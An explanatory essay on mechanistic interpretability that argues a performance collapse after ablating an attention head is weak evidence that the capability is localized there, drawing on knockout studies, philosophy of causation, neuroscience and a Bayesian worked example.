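# Why ablation-induced collapse is weak evidence that a capability has been localized

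## Ablation experiments and what they are used to show

In an ablation, or knockout, researchers disable part of a neural network and then measure what the network can no longer do. Brain researchers have long used the same method, inferring what a region does from what a patient or an animal loses when that region is damaged or removed. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* calls ablation the simplest kind of intervention on both artificial and biological networks. The disabled part, or "component", may be an attention head, a neuron, a layer, a weight or a direction in the space of the network's internal values.

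Early researchers often disabled units at random to learn about networks in general, and they found that performance tends to decline gradually as the damage grows. In targeted ablation, the researcher instead disables a chosen component and looks for a collapse, meaning a large fall in measured performance on some task. If performance collapses, researchers usually conclude that the ability was located in that component.

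Most such experiments on language models belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings that produce a model's behavior. The field exists because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the work as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, propose a role for each part, and test the proposal. They also warn that networks do not naturally divide into heads or neurons, since a single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anyone testing whether "this head does arithmetic" is therefore already assuming that a head is a sensible unit to assign a role to.

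### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), and each of these adds its output to each token's vector. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

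Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far, and it "attends to" the tokens it gives large weights. It then sums information from the tokens in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Millière and Buckner give the example of an induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head matches the second "cat" to the first, attends to the word that followed the first, and raises the probability of "sat".

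An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers often think of MLPs as a kind of memory for associations. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine each token's probability of coming next.

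Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write this structure out in equations. If normalization steps are left aside, the final vector is

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l,h} a_{l,h} + \sum_{l} m_l$$

where $x_0$ is the vector for the input token, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$.

Researchers knock out an attention head by deleting its term from the sum that forms the residual stream. This can also change later terms, because every head and MLP in the layers above computes its output from the running sum. The measured effect of a knockout therefore combines the loss of one vector with the later layers' response to its absence.

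### One ablation, step by step

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example because its procedure is standard and its results are about as strong as this kind of evidence gets. The models include Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), and the tasks include GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems.

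They first run the intact model on the benchmark and record its accuracy. Then they choose a head and set its output to the zero vector, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. (Zero is one option. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists others, such as the head's average output.) They run the same benchmark again, with everything else in the model as it was, and subtract:

$$\Delta_h T = \mathrm{Acc}_T(M) - \mathrm{Acc}_T(M \setminus \{h\})$$

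Here $M$ is the model, $T$ the task and $h$ the missing head. A large $\Delta$ marks the head as important for the task.

Even the second step can go wrong. An attention block passes the outputs of all its heads through a shared matrix, which mixes them before they enter the residual stream, so a head's output has to be set to zero before the mixing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that applied the zero after the mixing, which erased part of every head's contribution. Huang compared the faulty and correct versions on GPT-2 small, an older model with 144 heads. The two versions' results were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

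Testing heads one at a time is also slow. Picking five heads greedily from 1,024 takes 5,120 benchmark runs. Bair and colleagues instead knock out random groups of heads, record the accuracy for each group, and fit a regression to find a few heads that account for most of the lost accuracy. This needs as few as 100 runs. The method assumes that the effect of removing several heads is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each, and it treats any interaction between them as noise.

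Removing the top five mathematics heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 41 percentage points on GSM8K and about one point on a set of general benchmarks. Two heads, number 21 in layer 16 and number 13 in layer 15, together accounted for 35 points. Removing heads that the method picked out on GSM8K also lowered the score on a separate arithmetic test by about 60 points, so the effect is not limited to GSM8K.

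### Patching, steering and fine-tuning

Three other interventions often come up alongside ablation. Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on the same sentence about Germany and replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the France run. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carried information that the answer depends on.

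Steering adds a chosen vector to the model's activations as it runs to push its behavior in some direction, such as towards refusing a request. Zhang and colleagues organize their survey around first locating the components responsible for a behavior and then manipulating them. If researchers mislocate those components, the error can carry over into their attempt to control the behavior.

Fine-tuning is further training on a small, selected set of data. Unlike patching and steering, it changes the model's weights, so its effects last. Developers use it to add or suppress abilities, and researchers use it to check whether a suppressed ability comes back.

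### The inference

Set out as an argument, the reasoning from a knockout to a location runs like this:

1. The model did the task well.
2. Researchers disabled component C.
3. The model then failed the task.
4. Therefore C is where the capability is located.

The first three lines report an experiment. The fourth is a claim of localization, meaning that a small, named set of components contains or computes a capability. A capability is what a model can do across many inputs and prompts, but the experiment measured a score.

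The first three lines do show that C makes a causal difference to the score, provided the knockout is well run. This roughly follows the interventionist theory of causation, which Millière and Buckner draw on. On that theory, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second with all else fixed. Researchers can't establish this just by observing that C is active during arithmetic, or by finding that they can decode the numbers from its output.

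The problem is that many things make a causal difference to a score. Bair and colleagues found a head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B whose removal lowered the mathematics score by 81 points, far more than removing the five mathematics heads together. All three premises hold for this head. But it would be a mistake to conclude that mathematics is located there, because removing it also lowered the score on writing code by 63 points and on the general benchmarks by 38, and the damaged model often repeated itself. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and filter them out of their lists. They are right to do so, but the filter relies on extra evidence that the four-line argument does not include.

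Passing the filter does not show that a head performs the addition. Earlier research on the same model found that, of the two heads whose ablation lowered the score by 35 points, one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. This suggests that the heads may fetch the numbers and something else may add them. If so, they are supporting components, which the capability depends on but which do not perform the addition itself. Ablating them would make the benchmark score collapse whether they add the numbers or only fetch them.

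Bair and colleagues are fairly careful. They define a task-specific head as one whose removal badly hurts one task and barely affects others, so the knockout result is enough to show that a head meets the definition. They also report that these heads are necessary but not sufficient, since a model that kept them and lost most of the others did poorly. But they also say that a drop in accuracy indicates that a head "was responsible for some amount of task-specific computation", and they call capability localization a general organizing principle of transformer language models. Those are claims about the model's internal workings, and the first would be doubtful for a head that only fetches information.

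People draw four conclusions from results like these. The first is that arithmetic is located in these heads. The second is that the components that matter form the circuit for the task, which is the part of the network that carries out the computation step by step. Third, some conclude that a model without the components no longer has the capability, and Bair and colleagues suggest that knockouts could be used for "targeted capability removal". The fourth is that a system is safe because its developers have found the dangerous capability and switched it off.

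A mistake about the last two would be serious, and the same study shows how one could happen. Bair and colleagues also tested WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In two smaller Llama models, removing a single head lowered the score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, and left general language performance intact. Someone who ran only those tests could conclude that the models had lost a dangerous capability. But the score also fell to chance on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge with a very similar structure. Bair and colleagues concluded that the head probably helps the models answer multiple-choice knowledge questions. If so, the models lost a way of answering the test, and the scores don't show how much they still knew about pathogens.

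### Gregory's radio

The British psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out the gap in this argument before language models existed, in his first paper, which he gave at an early cybernetics meeting at the National Physical Laboratory. He recalled the point in an interview for Web of Stories. Removing a part from a radio may make the radio howl, but that does not show that the part was "a suppressor for howling". Gregory thought that many neurologists made the same mistake when they concluded from a symptom after brain damage that the lost tissue had been suppressing it.

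His explanation of the error applies to transformers with little change. A radio with a part missing is a different system, in which each remaining part works differently because its surroundings have changed. The howl is a behavior of that new system. In a transformer, the later layers are the remaining parts, and the altered residual stream is their new surroundings. The howl appears after the damage, whereas in a collapse a behavior disappears, but in both cases the experimenter mistakes the behavior of the damaged system for a description of the missing part.

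In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran the experiment on a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated an old game-playing chip, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped every game. Some of the rest were needed for only one game, so the usual reasoning would label them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions such as adding and aren't specific to any game.

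Knockouts are still informative. Gregory himself granted that, very broadly, different functions are located in different parts of the brain. Removing a component that had no part in the task would be unlikely to cause a collapse, so a collapse is some evidence for a localization claim, and the question is how strong that evidence is.

Huang tested GPT-2 small on continuing a repeated sequence of words. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the probability of the correct word by about a third on average, while removing a randomly chosen head changed it by about 3%. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads matched the chosen five, so the effect was certainly real. It is much less clear whether the effect was specific to copying. Huang compared the damage with the damage on an arithmetic task and found a suggestive difference, but it weakened when the experiment was repeated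 with more examples.

Huang ranks causal claims in five levels, from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, an effect of intervention, a specific causal contribution, and a mechanistic role. The GPT-2 result reaches the third level, an effect of intervention. Saying that a capability is located in those heads, in the sense that they compute it, would require evidence of a mechanistic role.

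## Five things "localized" can mean

A researcher who says that a capability is localized in a component may mean any of five things: that the model can't do the task without the component, that removing the component harms only this capability, that the component can do the task alone, that nothing else in the network could do it, or that the computation happens there. A component can satisfy some of these and not others. An invented network can illustrate this because we can specify what every part does.

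The network has two tasks: adding two numbers, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Part P reads the two numbers and passes them on. A1 and A2 are duplicate adders. Each takes the numbers from P and computes their sum, and one working adder is enough for a right answer. S judges sentiment. G rescales every output, and without it no answer is usable. Knockouts give these results:

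| Part removed | Addition | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | works | works |
| G | fails | fails |
| P | fails | works |
| A1 | works | works |
| A1 and A2 | fails | works |
| S | works | fails |

Someone who didn't know the design and tested the parts one at a time would conclude that P matters for addition and the adders don't. The example is plausible because some heads in real models seem to behave like P, and real models also have backups like A2.

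### The five claims as tests

As before, $\mathrm{Acc}_T(M)$ is the model's accuracy on task $T$, and $M \setminus C$ is the model without $C$, where $C$ can now be one component or a set of them. $\mathrm{Acc}_T(C)$ is the accuracy when only $C$ works and everything else is set to a neutral value. $M[C \to R]$ is the model with $C$ replaced by some other device $R$.

Necessity means that the task fails without $C$, under the conditions tested:

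$$\mathrm{Acc}_T(M \setminus C) \ll \mathrm{Acc}_T(M)$$

P and G are each necessary for addition, and so are the two adders as a pair, but A1 by itself is not. Whether a part is necessary can depend on the conditions. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's memory system. Several studies had found it unnecessary for recalling memories, although it can be sufficient for recall. The paper concludes that such an area is only "dispensable given a defined set of conditions".

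Specificity adds that every other task $U$ in the comparison survives:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_U(M \setminus C) \approx \mathrm{Acc}_U(M)$$

P counts as specific to addition here only because the comparison task is sentiment. If the network could also subtract, using P to read the numbers and a separate part to subtract them, removing P would break both addition and subtraction, while removing the adders would break only addition. Accuracy on the comparison task must also start high enough to fall. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on the arithmetic task that Huang used for comparison, so no knockout could have lowered its accuracy there.

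Sufficiency means that $C$ can do the task when the rest of the network is out of action:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_T(C) \approx \mathrm{Acc}_T(M)$$

No single part is sufficient for addition, because an adder with no P has nothing to add. The sets {P, A1, G} and {P, A2, G} are each sufficient. To test whether $C$ is sufficient, researchers have to knock out everything except $C$, rather than $C$ itself.

Exclusivity means that $C$ is sufficient and that no set of components can do the task unless it includes all of $C$. For every set $D$:

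$$\mathrm{Acc}_T(D) \approx \mathrm{Acc}_T(M) \;\Rightarrow\; C \subseteq D$$

The set {S, G} is exclusive for sentiment, but no set is exclusive for addition, because the network can add with either adder alone. Exclusivity is the hardest claim to establish, since it concerns every other set of components. The 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs, and a backup may involve more than two heads. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, which simulates brain damage, treats a deficit that appears only after a particular combination of lesions as a hallmark of a function with this kind of backup.

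The last claim is that $C$ stores the information or performs the computation. One way to test it is to put a device in the place of $C$ that does one known operation $f$ and nothing else. If $C$ contributes $f$, the task should survive that swap and fail when the device does something less:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_T(M[C \to f]) \approx \mathrm{Acc}_T(M), \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_T(M[C \to \text{less than } f]) \ll \mathrm{Acc}_T(M)$$

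If a researcher replaces both adders with an ordinary adding circuit, addition still works, but it fails if the replacement passes the two numbers along without adding them. A device that only copies the two numbers can replace P with no loss, so the network doesn't need P to do any adding. To test for storage, the researcher would change the stored item instead. If S holds a list of positive words, adding "dreadful" to the list should change the verdict on sentences that contain it.

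Activation patching is a weaker test than this. Suppose the network is working on 3 + 4 and the researcher copies in the adders' outputs from a run on 5 + 6. The answer becomes 11. Copying in P's output from that run also gives 11, because the adders add whatever they receive. Patching therefore doesn't distinguish P, which reads the numbers, from the adders.

A patch can also succeed through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives an example with three internal values. One differs between inputs, but later layers ignore it. Another could change the output but is normally dormant. The third carries the difference that produces the output. A patch acting through the ignored and dormant values can reproduce the right answer, though the unmodified model doesn't get its answer that way. Similarly, successfully replacing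 a part of the model with an adder shows that an adder would work there, but not quite that the original part was an adder.

The knockouts bear on the five claims as follows:

| Part removed | What the result supports | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| G | G is necessary for both tasks | G is specific to either task |
| P | P is necessary for addition and specific to it | Nothing |
| A1 | None of the five claims | A1 is necessary for addition, or belongs to an exclusive set for it |
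| A1 and A2 | The pair is necessary for addition and specific to it | Nothing |
| S | S is necessary for sentiment and specific to it | Nothing |

None of these knockouts by itself establishes sufficiency, exclusivity or computation. The results are the same for P as for the pair of adders, so a researcher could not tell from these data which of them adds.

### Double dissociation

Brain researchers have a stricter test than a single knockout. In a double dissociation, damage to one area impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second area does the reverse. In the textbook case, damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it. As *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains, researchers infer from this pattern that the two areas are relatively independent in function.

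If a lesion harms addition but spares sentiment, addition may just be the more fragile task, and any damage might have hurt it first. The test is an improvement because a second lesion that harms sentiment but spares addition makes that explanation unlikely.

P and S pass the double dissociation test. Removing P breaks addition but spares sentiment, and removing S does the reverse. This shows that the two tasks depend on different parts, but it doesn't show where addition happens, and no adding happens in P. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions* names necessity and functional specificity as the essential evidence for connecting an area to a function. P meets that standard, which is fine if "connecting" means only that addition depends on P.

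Even the independence of the two areas can be disputed. The classical inference assumes that the mind consists of separable modules, but *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature reporting double dissociations in distributed systems without such modules, including artificial neural networks.

### Woodward on causes

The philosopher James Woodward developed the best-known modern version of the interventionist theory of causation behind knockout experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out four requirements for an intervention that tests whether X causes Y. The intervention must take complete control of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens in a drug trial when patients improve because they expect to. It must not be caused by anything that affects Y by such a route. It must leave Y's other causes unchanged,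 except those on the path through X.

On this account, X can be a total cause or a direct cause of Y. It is a total cause if changing X changes Y when the rest of the system is free to respond. It is a direct cause if changing X changes Y while interventions hold every other variable fixed at some value. Suppose X affects Y directly with strength $a$ and through an intermediate Z with strength $bc$. The total effect is $a + bc$, so if $a = -bc$, the two routes cancel and no intervention on X alone changes Y, even though X is a direct cause. A knockout with no effect therefore doesn't show that the component had no causal role.

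A1 has no total effect on the network's answers, because A2 takes over when A1 is off. With A2 off, however, the network can add only when A1 is on. The encyclopedia describes the same procedure in genetics: when a backup gene takes over from a disabled one, geneticists keep the backup inactive and vary the original. Combined interventions also distinguish P from the adders. If the adders' outputs are fixed, changing P doesn't change the answer, so P affects the answer only through them.

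Woodward's theory therefore supports the claim that P is a cause of right answers, and it offers a way to trace the route. But it doesn't imply that every cause is a location, and G is also a cause of right answers.

### Craver on the parts of a mechanism

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed the mutual manipulability condition for identifying the components of a mechanism. A part of a system is a component of the mechanism if changing what the part does changes what the system does, and changing what the system does also changes what the part does.

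Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, turned this into a set of matched experiments. Their example is a worm that backs away when something touches its head. To show that a neuron is part of the mechanism, researchers would block the neuron, touch the head and find the response altered. They would also stimulate the neuron directly and see the worm reverse, and touch the head normally and see the neuron fire. The neuron's activity would have to be of the same kind, and in overlapping ranges, across these experiments. For example, overstimulating a touch neuron can kill it, but brushing the worm's head with a hair never does, so those two experiments don't match.

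A knockout is only the first of these experiments. P would pass all of them, since inserting two numbers at P makes the network output their sum, and P becomes active whenever someone asks for a sum. P should pass, because it is part of the mechanism for addition, but a component can be part of that mechanism without doing the adding itself.

Craver and colleagues offer these experiments as sufficient evidence, and they describe two kinds of part that the experiments can miss. A person who loses one kidney can still regulate the blood, because the other kidney takes over, as A2 does for A1. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Removing the bracket stops the bicycle, but stimulating it doesn't drive the bicycle, and it doesn't change when someone pedals. G is like the bracket. In Craver's original account, both directions have to fail to show that a part is irrelevant.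 A1 responds to every sum, so its harmless removal doesn't show that it is irrelevant.

Critics of the original condition objected that nobody can intervene on a whole independently of its parts. The matched experiments avoid this problem by intervening on the input that starts the process. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025), argue that the revision does not achieve its aim. This dispute is about how to define a mechanism's parts, and its outcome does not change a knockout result.

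### Mackie on needed parts of sufficient sets

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, starts with a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, since an overturned stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Mackie calls it an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

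The network's conditions for a right sum have this form:

$$(P \land A_1 \land G) \;\lor\; (P \land A_2 \land G)$$

Every part of the formula is an INUS condition. P and G are also necessary because they appear in both halves, so knocking out either one causes a collapse. A1 is not necessary because it appears in only one half.

Mackie adds that when people say A caused a particular event, they usually imply that every sufficient set present at the time included A. P passes this test, but neither adder does, because both run on every sum. Mackie allows for special cases, but on this reading a researcher who calls P "the cause" of a right answer is using the word in its ordinary sense, even though P reads the numbers and the adders add them.

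Mackie also explains why it seems odd to say that G causes addition. Someone who asks "What causes influenza?" may want to know why some people catch it and others don't, or why some people catch it when the virus is present. The second question treats the virus as background, just as asking why a working network can add treats G as background. Using a control task such as sentiment makes that choice explicit.

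### Claims stronger than the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability researchers often claim more than their methods can show. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). Ablation is an intervention, the middle rung. When ablating a circuit changes a model's behavior, they write, the result is an effect of that ablation, "not yet a unique localisation".

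For 186 claims in 50 papers, they compared the rung of each claim's wording with the rung of its method. Of the 185 they could score, 53.5% used wording that could imply more than the method supports. The figure fell to 47% when they stopped counting cases that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%.

These figures are rough. A language model did the first round of coding under human oversight, and the seven models that repeated it agreed moderately with one another. A claim hedged with "may" still counted at full strength. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how a reader could interpret the words, and that the gap doesn't make the underlying findings unreliable.

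Their treatment of necessity is also stricter than it needs to be. They consider "necessary for the behavior" too strong a claim for an ablation result, partly because one of their standards for necessity is that no alternative achieves the same behavior, which is closer to exclusivity. They also place necessity on the counterfactual rung because it concerns what the model would have done on a specific input. But unlike a doctor with a patient, researchers can run a network twice on the same input, once with the component and once without. If necessity means failure under the tested conditions, a well-run ablation establishes it.

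*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) defends ablation on similar grounds, arguing that if removing a head degrades performance, the head "must have been contributing causally". This is true of P and G, but it doesn't show what they contribute. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against assigning a head a meaningful role even when the head matters to the behavior, information can be read from it, and the effect of its ablation can be undone. For example, restoring P's output restores the right answer, and a simple decoder could even read the sum from that output by adding the two numbers itself.

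### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient"

Neuroscientists often report that a group of cells is "necessary and sufficient" for a behavior. "Sufficient" here usually means that activating the cells produces the behavior, not that the cells could produce it alone. Motojiro and Motoyuki Yoshihara argued in 2018 that biologists should give up the phrase. In logic, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, because every square has those properties and every polygon with those properties is a square. No experiment on a gene or a neuron shows that kind of equivalence. The Yoshiharas proposed "indispensable" and "inducing" instead.

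Grace Lindsay makes a broader case in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study...* A complex behavior needs many conditions that are sufficient only together, and neuroscientists almost never know all of them. Chemical signals can change how a circuit responds, so stimulating the same area may produce a behavior in one experiment and not in another. Lindsay would keep lesion experiments but use them to model behavior as a process, instead of treating it as a thing with a list of conditions.

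The best defense of the phrase "necessary and sufficient" comes from Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*. They reply that geneticists use the words as shorthand for two experimental results. A gene is necessary if disabling it stops a process, and sufficient if extra or misplaced activity starts it. Geneticists who call a gene sufficient don't mean that it would work on its own. Anderson and Sternberg add that a necessary gene may be one of several, and that the process may still occur without it under other conditions. When researchers manipulate a whole population of cells, the words describe the population, since different cells may account for each result.

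They also defend the experiments. Cancer researchers spent decades studying changes in cells that led nowhere before genetic tests identified the genes that drive the disease. Activity that merely accompanies a process is easy to find, and a knockout can help researchers avoid pursuing it.

This defense works as long as readers take "necessary" and "sufficient" as descriptions of experimental results. In the invented network, removing P stops addition and inserting numbers at P produces their sum, so P is necessary and sufficient for addition in the geneticists' sense. Anyone who knows the convention will read that as a report of two results, but other readers may well take it to mean that P does the adding.

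Anderson and Sternberg's distinction between "permissive" and "instructive" factors helps with part of this problem. Gasoline is permissive because a car needs it, but a full tank doesn't make the car go faster than a half-full one. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Removing either stops the car, so telling them apart requires increasing them. This kind of test would separate G from P, since turning up G doesn't produce a sum but putting new numbers into P does. It wouldn't separate P from the adders, because both are instructive. To separate those, a researcher would need to replace P with a device that can only copy.

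## How strongly a collapse supports localization

A piece of evidence supports a hypothesis only as far as it is likelier under that hypothesis than under its rivals. A wet street is good evidence of rain if the only alternative is a dry night. It is useless for deciding between rain and a street-cleaning truck, since either would leave the street wet. Bayes' rule puts this as a formula. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$,

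$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, even dramatic evidence does not change the odds between the two hypotheses.

### Three hypotheses about one head

Suppose a researcher picks an attention head in a model that does arithmetic well. The head may carry the capability, meaning that it performs the computation itself, it may be a supporting component, as P was in the invented network, or it may be irrelevant to arithmetic. Suppose the probabilities before any experiment are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, respectively. These figures are illustrative, but their pattern is reasonable because most heads probably contribute little to any one task, and a computation usually needs several other parts to supply its inputs and pass on its result.

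Suppose also that knocking out the head makes the score collapse with probability 0.9 if the head either carries the capability or is a supporting component, and 0.02 if it is irrelevant. Knocking out an irrelevant head might cause a collapse by chance or by disturbing later layers.

In a model with 1,000 heads in these proportions, 50 carry the capability, 150 support it and 800 are irrelevant. If the researcher knocks out each head in turn, the score collapses for 45 of the carriers, 135 of the supporting heads and 16 of the irrelevant ones, or 196 in all. A head whose removal causes a collapse therefore has a 23% chance of carrying the capability, a 69% chance of supporting it and an 8% chance of being irrelevant.

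This knockout raises the probability that the head matters to arithmetic from 20% to 92%, and more than quadruples the probability that it carries the capability. Both increases come entirely from ruling out irrelevance. Carriers and supporting heads are equally likely to cause a collapse when ablated (the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9), so supporting heads are still three times as common as carriers among the heads that caused one, just as they were before the experiment. A researcher who concluded after each collapse that arithmetic was located in that head would be wrong about three times in four.

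Larger benchmarks and cleaner ablations would hardly help, because they can raise the share of carriers to at most 25%. Even if removing an irrelevant head never caused a collapse, only 45 of the remaining 180 heads would be carriers.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) make the same point in statistical terms in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would settle its value. They argue that the effect of intervening on a component is identifiable, since the researcher controls both the model and the intervention. However, they argue that the "locus" of a mechanism is not identifiable from the size of these effects, because networks often contain several routes to the same output, each sufficient by itself. Supporting components are a second reason, which would apply even in a network with only one route to the output.

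Backup routes also make 0.9 a high estimate of the probability that removing a carrier causes a collapse. In the invented network, removing either adder did no harm, while removing P always stopped addition. If half the carriers had a backup that fully replaced them, that probability would drop to about 0.5, and the chance that a head whose removal caused a collapse was a carrier would fall to 14%.

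### Adding specificity and a transplant

To change the odds between carrying and supporting, researchers need a result that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, such as a collapse in arithmetic that spares other tasks. A head that performs arithmetic should rarely be needed for anything else, while a head that fetches numbers or formats answers may serve several tasks. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.81 for a carrier, 0.27 for a supporting head and 0.01 for an irrelevant one. The likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 in favor of carrying cancels the 3 to 1 advantage that supporting heads started with, so each hypothesis ends up at about 45%.

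A transplant could help distinguish a component that carries the capability from one that only supports it. Researchers would copy the component into a model that can't do the task and check whether that model now can. Even a carrier might fail, because the new model may not supply the numbers to be added in a form the component can use, so we assume it has a 0.6 chance of passing. A supporting component would pass only if its support were all the new model lacked, so we assume a chance of 0.1. For an irrelevant component, we assume 0.01.

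| Evidence so far | Carries the capability | Supports it | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Collapse | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Collapse, other tasks spared | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| The same, plus a passed transplant | 0.85 | 0.14 | under 0.01 |

The last row assumes that, among supporting components, those that passed the specificity test are no likelier than the rest to pass the transplant, and that the same independence holds in the other two groups. (The specificity row doesn't need this assumption, because 0.81, 0.27 and 0.01 are already probabilities of both results together.) The assumption fails if the tests share a flaw. For example, if every test uses multiple-choice questions, a head that only helps the model choose an answer could pass all of them. If supporting heads that pass the specificity test pass the transplant with probability 0.3 instead of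 0.1, the final figure for carrying drops from 85% to about 67%.

### The objection that collapses are rare

Defenders of localization have a good reply, that if almost everything in a model is dispensable, a part whose removal ruins arithmetic must have something special to do with arithmetic. *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that researchers can remove many attention heads with little or no effect, while removing a few others severely damages a task. Neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs, show something similar. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or "experts". Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the active expert neurons' outputs on each pass raised the model's loss, a measure of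 its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

The rarity of collapses does make a collapse stronger evidence, and the calculation already accounts for this. A collapse is 45 times as likely for a head that matters as for an irrelevant one (0.9 against 0.02), which is why the probability of irrelevance fell from 80% to 8%. But the rarity of collapses only helps to separate heads that matter from heads that don't. Most objects in a house could be removed without making a particular lamp go dark. If removing one does make it go dark, that object must have been connected with the light, but it could be the bulb or the fuse.

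Making collapses much rarer barely changes the probability that a head whose removal causes one is a carrier. Suppose that 98% of heads are irrelevant, that removing an irrelevant head causes a collapse only once in 1,000 cases, and that supporting heads still outnumber carriers by three to one. Fewer than 2% of all knockouts now cause a collapse, but a head whose removal causes one has a 24% chance of being a carrier, compared with 23% before.

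The objection would succeed if supporting heads were much less likely than carriers to cause a collapse. If their probability of causing one were 0.3 instead of 0.9, the chance that the ablated head is a carrier would rise to 42%. Supporting heads may be that much less likely to cause a collapse on some tasks, if the model has many ways to fetch a number and only one way to add, but there is no general reason to expect this. In the study by Bair and colleagues, nearly every task depended on the head whose removal did the most damage to mathematics.

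Tigges and colleagues' result also supports the objection less than it appears to. They chose the weakest outputs afresh on each pass, so a neuron that is unnecessary for one token may have one of the strongest outputs on the next. Their result therefore does not show that 92.2% of the neurons are useless.

### Why breaking is easier than improving

Training itself gives a reason to expect harm from almost any interference. It adjusts a model's weights, written $\theta$, to reduce the loss $L(\theta)$. Suppose training has reached a minimum, where no small change to the weights would reduce the loss further, and someone then adds a small random change $u$. The new loss is approximately

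$$L(\theta + u) \approx L(\theta) + u^{\top}\nabla L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^{\top} H u$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss, and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the random changes average to zero and have covariance $\Sigma$, a matrix giving their typical size in each direction, then the slope term disappears from the average:

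$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta + u)] - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If a model has two weights with curvatures of 4 and 1, adding independent noise of variance 0.01 to each raises the loss on average by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times (4 + 1) = 0.025$. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, checked the formula on fine-tuned networks by averaging over 100 random changes and found an error under 3%.

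The formula holds for small changes at any point. At a minimum, the loss can't curve downward in any direction, so the term on the right can't be negative. On average, a small random change to a fully trained model therefore raises its loss or leaves it the same.

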